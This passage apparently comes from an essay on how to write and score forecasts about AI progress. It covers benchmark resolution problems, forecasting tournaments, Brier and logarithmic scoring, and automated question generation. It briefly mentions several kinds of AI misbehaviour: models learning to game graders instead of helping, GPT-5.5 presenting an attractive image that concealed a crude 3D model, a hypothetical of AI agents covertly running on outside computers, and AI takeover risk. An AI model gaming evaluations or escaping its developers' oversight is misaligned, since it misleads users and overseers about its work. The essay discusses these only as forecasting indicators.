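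The forecasters overestimated the score, but their error is weak evidence that AI improved more slowly than they expected. Epoch AI estimated that 5 to 10 percent of the problems were flawed, and all the models it had tried had together solved only 87 percent. The median forecast of 88 percent was therefore close to the highest score anyone could expect. However, Epoch AI doubted that the flaws explained why the score was only 80 percent, and suggested that models may simply have failed to solve the remaining problems.

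OSWorld changed while people were still forecasting it. An update in July 2025 altered most of its tasks, and about a tenth of them depend on live websites, so the scores of 24.5 percent at the start of the year and 72.6 percent at the end came from partly different tests. Epoch AI first published the final score as 66.3 percent, and its later correction raised the forecasters' error from about 6 points to nearly 13. For FrontierMath, the starting score of 24 percent came from OpenAI and the final score came from Epoch AI. When Epoch AI ran its own tests of the same early model, it scored at most 18.7 percent.

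The questions could still be resolved. But a forecaster who states a prediction about AI's programming ability in 2030 as a score on a 2024 test may be judged right or wrong on something nobody cares about by then.

### Good forecasts and fear of AI

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute held a tournament in which 169 experts and superforecasters made predictions on subjects ranging from the price of hydrogen to human extinction. By September 2025 the institute could grade 38 of the 172 questions. Its *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports the probability each group had given to what happened in AI.

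| Result | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition problems) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (reading long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

Experts and superforecasters both underestimated AI progress, superforecasters more so. The experts gave the Olympiad outcome almost four times as much probability as the superforecasters did, which puts them nearly two bits ahead on that question. But the two groups were about equally accurate over all 38 questions. Both were too optimistic about climate technology, where they expected hydrogen from renewable electricity to be much cheaper than it turned out to be. The record therefore doesn't support a general rule that forecasters underestimate technology.

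Individual forecasters failed to beat two very simple methods, predicting that nothing would change and predicting that the current trend would continue. Many questions were about unlikely events or things that change slowly, which suits these methods. The median of all the forecasts was considerably more accurate than individual forecasts, but it still did not beat the prediction that the trend would continue.

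Todd found a similar order when he scored forecasts against what happened in the 18 months up to October 2026. Superforecasters and the public had predicted much slower progress than occurred, AI experts somewhat slower, and the heads of AI companies a little faster. He suggests that what those leaders expected in six months usually took between six and 18. Amodei's prediction about code at Anthropic was at the 18-month end of that range.

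These results are consistent with the grades for *AI 2027*. Progress was slower than the scenario predicted but faster than the superforecasters expected. One commentator can therefore say that AI has fallen short of predictions and another that it has surpassed them, and both are right about the predictions they have in mind.

The tournament's organizers had hoped that accuracy on near-term questions would show whose views about the distant future deserve more trust. But the correlations between short-run accuracy and beliefs about long-term risks were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. People who fear AI can point out that the superforecasters, who were less worried about it, badly underestimated its progress, while those who don't can answer that the most accurate forecasters were no more afraid than the rest.

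The test had only 38 graded questions, many unrelated to AI, so it could easily have missed a weak relationship. More questions resolve in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1 percent chance and experts 9 percent. The question specifies a judge and a deadline, but lets Bostrom decide what counts as AGI.

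## How to write and score a resolvable AI forecast, and what it costs

The Bostrom question at least has a judge and a deadline, which many public predictions about AI lack. A consultant might tell her clients that "AI agents will soon do most office work", which contains at least four loose terms. She could make the prediction resolvable in an afternoon, but it would be longer, duller and far more likely to embarrass her by being proved wrong.

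### The clairvoyance test

A forecaster can check the wording of a forecast by imagining a clairvoyant who reads it and must say whether the event will happen, without asking what the forecaster meant. Tetlock and Mellers call this the *clairvoyance test* in *Intelligent Management of Intelligence Agencies*. In a textbook passage reproduced on Wikipedia's *Talk:Clarity test*, the clairvoyant can read every future newspaper, instrument reading and technical report. If she still has to ask a question, the wording is unclear, because she already has all the facts.

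Given the consultant's sentence, she would have to ask a good deal:

- When does "soon" end?
- Whose office work counts, and does it include a nurse's paperwork?
- Does "do" mean that agents could do the work, or that companies have them do it?
- Is "most" a share of hours, tasks or wages?
- Has an agent done a task if a person had to correct it?

The clairvoyant test can reveal loose wording but not missing evidence, so the criteria also have to name a source. A clairvoyant would know how many hours of office work AI agents did worldwide on a given day in 2028, but nobody will ever publish that figure.

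### One slogan, three questions

The ambiguity in "do" causes the most trouble. Agents may be able to do work that companies don't give them, and companies may give them a lot of work without cutting staff, so the consultant needs separate questions about ability, adoption and economic effect.

| Subject | Possible question |
|---|---|
| Ability | By December 31, 2027, will an AI agent score at least 75 percent on the Remote Labor Index, a test built from freelance projects? |
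| Adoption | In a survey of 2,000 randomly chosen US office workers in December 2027, will more than half say that AI agents completed most of their tasks in the past week, with nobody redoing the work? |
| Economic effect | Will the US Bureau of Labor Statistics estimate that employment in office and administrative support was at least 20 percent lower in May 2028 than in May 2025? |

The adoption question counts tasks rather than hours because an hour of an agent's time is not equivalent to an hour of a person's. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that by August 2026 the company's interactive agents were working six hours for every hour its employees worked. Counting hours would therefore credit agents with about 86 percent of the work, but even non-technical employees would have needed half their working week just to read everything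 their agents produced. A survey of tasks costs money, however, and workers can misjudge how much AI helps them, as the programmers in METR's trial did.

Employment figures are free and official, but they can fall because of a recession or stay steady while agents take over most tasks. OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, a study with the freelance marketplace Upwork, found that AI-related projects had larger budgets and involved more hours. If the consultant expects agents to create that kind of demand throughout the economy, she should answer yes on adoption and no on employment, a combination her original sentence could not express.

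### Pinning down the ability question

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) tests AI agents on 240 projects, mostly past freelance jobs, such as animations, floor plans and data analyses. The median project cost $200 and took a professional 11.5 hours. The agent receives the client's brief and files, and human evaluators compare its work with the professional's. The *automation rate* is the percentage of projects on which they judge the AI's work at least as good, meaning a reasonable client would accept it. The evaluators give an overall verdict because, in early trials, a design could satisfy every item on a checklist and still fall short of professional standards.

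The best agent scored 2.5 percent when the index came out in October 2025. By mid-2026 Anthropic's model Fable 5 had reached 15.8 percent, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. In November 2026 Anthropic's product page, *Claude Fable 5.2*, gave 41.3 percent for a later version.

After a rise like that, 50 percent by the end of 2027 is a poor threshold, even though it is the natural meaning of "most". The consultant and her critics would probably both expect the figure to reach 50 percent, so the result would not favor either of them. They are more likely to disagree about 75 percent.

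The index is little more than a year old, but it has already produced several of the problems that resolution criteria have to cover. The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* gave Fable 5's score as 16.1 percent, based on the 218 projects that evaluators could assess before the US government restricted access to the model. The score later changed to 15.8 percent. A question with a threshold of 16 percent would have resolved yes on the first figure and no on the second. Counting the 22 missing projects as failures would have given 14.6 percent.

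The choice of judge matters even more. The Center for AI Safety built an automated judge and adjusted it until it matched human verdicts on older models. The automated judge then scored GPT-5.5 at 17.9 percent, while people scored it at 6.25 percent. The agents' working conditions have also changed. Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, the official leaderboard, describes a budget of $30 per project for the early agents. Fable 5 had $150, and a second agent criticized its work before submission. A skeptic could fairly attribute some of the rise in scores to better conditions.

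Scores can also depend on how evaluators treat refusals caused by safety filters. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* describes other tests on which Fable 5 ranked at or near the top if an older model answered the questions it refused, but much lower if evaluators marked refusals as failures. The number of projects is also unclear. Scale Labs writes that official scores use only the 230 projects it keeps private, but a published score of 8.33 percent matches 20 projects out of 240 and doesn't match any whole number of projects out of 230.

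| Part | Criteria for the ability question |
|---|---|
| Measure | Automation rate on at least 230 projects, with refused and ungraded projects counting as failures |
| Threshold | 75 percent |
| Date | The score appears by December 31, 2027, and later corrections don't count |
| Source | The leaderboard of the Center for AI Safety or Scale Labs |
| Judge | Human evaluators |
| Setup | Any software and budget, including help from other AI models but not from people |
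| Fallback | If both leaderboards close early, the last score decides if it dates from the second half of 2027, and otherwise the question is void |

These criteria exclude scores that appear only on a company's own product page. The page for Fable 5.2 doesn't name the judges.

The fallback is the weakest part because Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index* copies its scores from the two leaderboards. If both vanished, the existing scores would still be available, but Epoch AI could not add new ones. A threshold also makes small differences look large. With about 240 projects, chance could move a score near 75 percent by five points either way, so scores of 74 and 76 percent indicate about the same level of AI ability. Asking forecasters for a median and a range avoids this problem but is less convenient for a bet between opponents.

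### What a high score could miss

A critic of the consultant might answer that we would learn little about offices from a score of 75 percent on this index. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, point out that evaluators must be able to inspect the results by eye or ear, so the projects lean toward multimedia. The tasks are also self-contained, so nobody has to ask the client what he really wants or know the company's policies. Brand and Burnham therefore expect high scores to mean that workers delegate more and spend longer checking, not that AI has replaced whole professions.

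In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) gave AI models tasks that Epoch AI's staff do regularly, such as designing graphics and planning research, and judged the results by the standards they expect of colleagues. The leading models earned 65 percent of the marks on average. The next month, Hong (2026) tested six models in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, and none met the standard for an employee. One of the six was Fable 5.2, which scored 41.3 percent on the freelance index. Epoch AI is a single research group, and its first round had only 11 tasks, but those tasks look more like office work than animation does.

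The usual remedy is to ask several questions instead of one. If the freelance index, a test of office tasks, the survey and the employment figures all move together, the flaws in each hardly matter. If they don't, people can still argue about which one counts, as readers could when the same *AI 2027* predictions gave a pace of 65 or 84 percent. Agreeing on weights in advance stops forecasters from choosing them to fit the outcome, but the weights may still be wrong.

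Companies also have a reason to aim at any score the public watches. Hong and colleagues compare some AI training to teaching a student to the SAT. Keeping projects private prevents a model from memorizing the answers, but a company can still train it on similar work. The output can also satisfy a judge without satisfying the client. In one project, the client wanted a floor plan and realistic pictures of a redesigned bathroom. GPT-5.5 made an attractive picture with an image generator, but the 3D model it supposedly showed was crude, which evaluators could discover only by opening the 3D file. Using several benchmarks reduces the risk if they are sound. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that Epoch AI reviewed eight benchmarks and could verify only one, found flaws in three, and had too little information to judge the other four.

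Some people think numbers are the wrong goal altogether, because a new idea can be worth more than a good estimate. Somebody who imagined the factory in 1750 would have been more useful than somebody who correctly guessed the decade in which British output would take off. This is a fair point about where to spend effort, but ideas and estimates can help each other. The idea of takeoff, for example, came before Christiano's test of it. No score can reward the person who thought of the idea, because forecasters earn points for answering questions, and a list of questions covers only what its writers thought to ask.

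### Two ways to score a probability

Suppose the consultant gives the ability question a probability of 0.9, a critic gives it 0.3, and an agent passes 75 percent in time. The *Brier score* is the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. The consultant gets (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01 and the critic gets (0.3 − 1)² = 0.49. Lower scores are better, and a forecaster's overall score is the average of her scores on all questions.

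The *logarithmic score* depends only on the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. With base-2 logarithms, it can be written as a penalty in bits, the unit Greenblatt used for Amodei's prediction. The consultant's penalty is 0.15 bits and the critic's is 1.74. The consultant leads by 1.58 bits because she gave the outcome three times the probability the critic did.

| Forecast | Brier, event happens | Brier, it doesn't | Bits, event happens | Bits, it doesn't |
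|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.01 | 0.81 | 0.15 | 3.32 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.3 | 0.49 | 0.09 | 1.74 | 0.51 |

Both are *proper scoring rules*, meaning that a forecaster does best on average by reporting what she believes. Suppose she believes 0.7 and reports *r*. Her expected Brier score is

0.7 × (1 − *r*)² + 0.3 × *r*² = 0.21 + (*r* − 0.7)²

which is lowest when *r* is 0.7. Without the squares, the expected penalty would be 0.7 − 0.4*r*, and she would do best by claiming to be certain.

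The Brier and logarithmic rules differ most for events that forecasters consider nearly impossible. If such an event happens, a forecaster who said 1 percent and one who said 0.01 percent get almost the same Brier score, 0.98 and 1.00. Their logarithmic penalties are 6.6 and 13.3 bits, and a forecaster who said zero gets an infinite penalty.

The same algebra shows how much rounding worsens a forecaster's score. Suppose she may say only "low", "medium" or "high", and a grader reads these as 1/6, 1/2 and 5/6. If her true probability is 0.60, saying "medium" raises her expected Brier score only slightly, from 0.240 to 0.250. If her true probability is 0.97, saying "high" raises the score from 0.029 to 0.048, an increase of nearly two thirds. Coarse categories therefore worsen scores most for people who have good reason to be confident.

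In *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment*, Friedman and colleagues (2018) rounded 888,328 forecasts about world politics into the probability categories that common phrases imply, including phrases that American intelligence analysts are supposed to use. Rounding consistently made the forecasts less accurate. The loss did not depend on extreme probabilities, on questions with short deadlines or on one particular scoring rule. The extra detail in the numbers therefore improved accuracy, at least for clear questions about politics.

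### Why a careful forecaster may regret it

A chatbot gave an F to Amodei's forecast, which included a percentage and a date. Nobody could properly grade Altman's forecast because it said "may". A forecaster who compares the two might well decide to be vague.

Tetlock and Mellers find the same incentive in American intelligence agencies. Politicians blame the agencies for missing one threat and then for exaggerating the next, so the safest estimate is one hedged too heavily to be proved wrong. Tetlock and Mellers invent an example that would look prescient whatever North Korea did. In it, the country will quite likely go on making threats, but a new leader makes a sharp turn toward confrontation or conciliation possible.

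Agencies also argue against using numbers because numbers suggest more rigor than analysts have and words convey uncertainty better. Tetlock and Mellers reply that readers interpret the words too differently, and that analysts who are unsure should give a range of numbers. They take more seriously the argument that probabilities don't apply to unique events such as the arrival of AGI, which have no past frequency to look up. But one can still check a forecaster's calibration over many events of different kinds.

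It takes many questions to tell a better forecaster from a slightly worse one by their scores. Suppose the true probability is 0.7 on every question, and one forecaster always says 0.7 while another always says 0.6. The better forecaster would need nearly 230 independent questions to have a 95 percent chance of being ahead on Brier score. Few people who write about AI will publish that many forecasts, so their reputations will depend in good part on luck.

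Scores protect a precise forecaster only if her audience looks at them. Tetlock and Mellers admit that the first agency to publish its scores might only reveal its mistakes, or do worse than prediction markets. They still think the risk is worth taking, and also suggest *adversarial collaboration*, in which opponents agree before the outcome on tests that could change their minds. Their example is a dispute about whether China's aims are expansionist or defensive, in which each side can explain away the other's evidence for years. One side might agree in advance to lower its confidence from 0.90 to 0.75 if China's navy becomes more aggressive than it expected, which implies a likelihood ratio of 3 to 1 against its view. People can still make excuses afterwards, but doing so is embarrassing once they have signed an agreement. Tetlock and Mellers are unsure whether a method from scientific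 disputes will work in political ones, where some participants care more about winning.

### Letting AI write and resolve the questions

Writing careful criteria also takes time, which AI can now reduce. Earlier automated systems mostly produced questions from regularly published data, such as weather and stock prices. In *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*, Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026) built a system that starts from news articles and company forecasts. AI agents turned 2,500 of these into 14,073 questions about the last months of 2025. Other agents rated the questions, and the system kept only those with top marks for quality and clarity. Removing duplicates left 1,499 questions.

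An expert later resolved 100 of the AI's questions by hand, taking an average of 13 minutes each, and had to annul three. Bosse and colleagues estimate from this that about 96 percent of the questions were sound. Metaculus, where people write the questions, has annulled about 8 percent of its own. The AI's advantage over Metaculus is uncertain, because three annulments in a sample of 100 are compatible with a failure rate anywhere from 1 to 8 percent. Forecasters who rated 149 of the AI's questions also rejected 12 as ambiguous or otherwise flawed.

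All three annulled questions would have passed the clairvoyance test. A government shutdown stopped data collection for one, and the other two relied on sources that did not publish the necessary figures.

AI agents also resolved the questions, with an estimated accuracy of about 95 percent. Three copies of Gemini 3 Pro searched the web, and Claude Opus 4.5 stepped in when they disagreed. The Gemini agents would not have annulled any questions. One question asked whether a US department would list certain grants on its website between mid-October and the end of December. Gemini looked at the page in January, saw that it had been updated during that period and gave an answer. Depending on its instructions, Opus either recognized that the current page could not answer the question or found archived copies. The agents also had trouble confirming that something obscure had *not* happened, because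 failing to find it in a search is only weak evidence.

Bosse and colleagues then used the questions to score AI forecasters. About 29 percent of the events happened, so a model that always forecast 0.29 would have had a Brier score of about 0.21. GPT-5 scored 0.149 and its smaller version, GPT-5 Mini, scored 0.155. The smaller model was slightly better calibrated but worse at distinguishing events that happened from those that didn't. Calibration alone is a poor guide to skill, since a model that always forecast 0.29 would be perfectly calibrated but unable to distinguish likely events from unlikely ones. Gemini 3 Pro did best, with 0.134. On a sample of 500 questions, its score improved from 0.141 to 0.132 when it used forecasts on three to five smaller questions about each one. This gives some support to breaking up a large claim, though the gain could be partly due to chance.

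These questions covered subjects such as drug approvals, court cases and hurricanes, and none of the 12 main topics was AI. The Food and Drug Administration announces drug approvals, but no authority will announce that AI agents do most office work. The automated judge of freelance projects gave inflated marks, which suggests that AI cannot yet reliably judge such claims either.

### A warning that may never get a score

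Some claims are hard to grade even when people try to word them well. In November 2026 Paul Christiano told an audience in Toronto that he saw "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years", as Forbes Australia reported in *'Sock puppets'* (2026). That sets a deadline of November 2029, but his sentence includes no probability, and "takeover" could mean anything from AI systems running most companies to the violent end of human government. If nothing like a takeover has happened by then, critics will say he was wrong, and he can fairly reply that a high risk is not a certainty.

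If he had said 30 percent and a critic had said 1 percent, everybody could see how far apart they were. He could also answer the same question every November, which would show whether he always put the danger three years away. A number separates how likely he thinks a takeover is from how much he fears one. Somebody who believes the chance is 5 percent but says "high risk" to get attention may feel that she is only being prudent. If she had to write 30 percent, she would know that she was misreporting her belief.

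The number would still be nearly impossible to score. If no takeover happens, the critic will have given that outcome a probability of 0.99 and Christiano 0.70. The critic would then lead by half a bit, and someone who had trusted them equally would now favor the critic by 1.4 to 1. If a takeover does happen, nobody may be left who is able or willing to score the forecasts. The only outcome that people can rely on being able to score would therefore count against Christiano, even if the risk had been exactly what he said.

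Earlier indicators can be more informative. According to Forbes Australia, Christiano worries that training rewards models for high scores instead of real help, and that models are learning to game the grading. Forecasters could ask whether, by the end of 2027, an independent evaluator will catch a leading company's AI agents running on outside computers for a month without the company's knowledge. Both sides might put the chance of this at 60 percent if a takeover is coming and 20 percent if not. Such a finding would then raise Christiano's estimate of the chance of a takeover from 30 to 56 percent and the critic's from 1 to 3 percent. Without one, Christiano's would fall to 18 percent.

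Nobody can check the 0.6, because there is no record of takeovers to show how often such incidents come first. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* calls good proxies for such long-run outcomes "elusive". It proposes scoring people on how well they predict other forecasters' judgments. *The Forecasting Proficiency Test* reports that, on ordinary questions, this identifies good forecasters almost as well as scoring them against real outcomes. But the method works because the crowd's forecast is usually fairly accurate, and nobody knows whether that is true for AI takeover.

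Christiano may also hope that his warning will prevent what it describes. A conditional question can allow for this by asking, for example, how probable a takeover is if no major government restricts the training of more powerful models by the end of 2027. If a government does restrict it, the question is void, and nobody learns what would have happened otherwise. Comparing forecasts with and without restrictions doesn't isolate their effect either, because governments are more likely to act after a frightening incident. Forecasters could reasonably expect more danger if there are restrictions than if there aren't, even if they think the restrictions would help.
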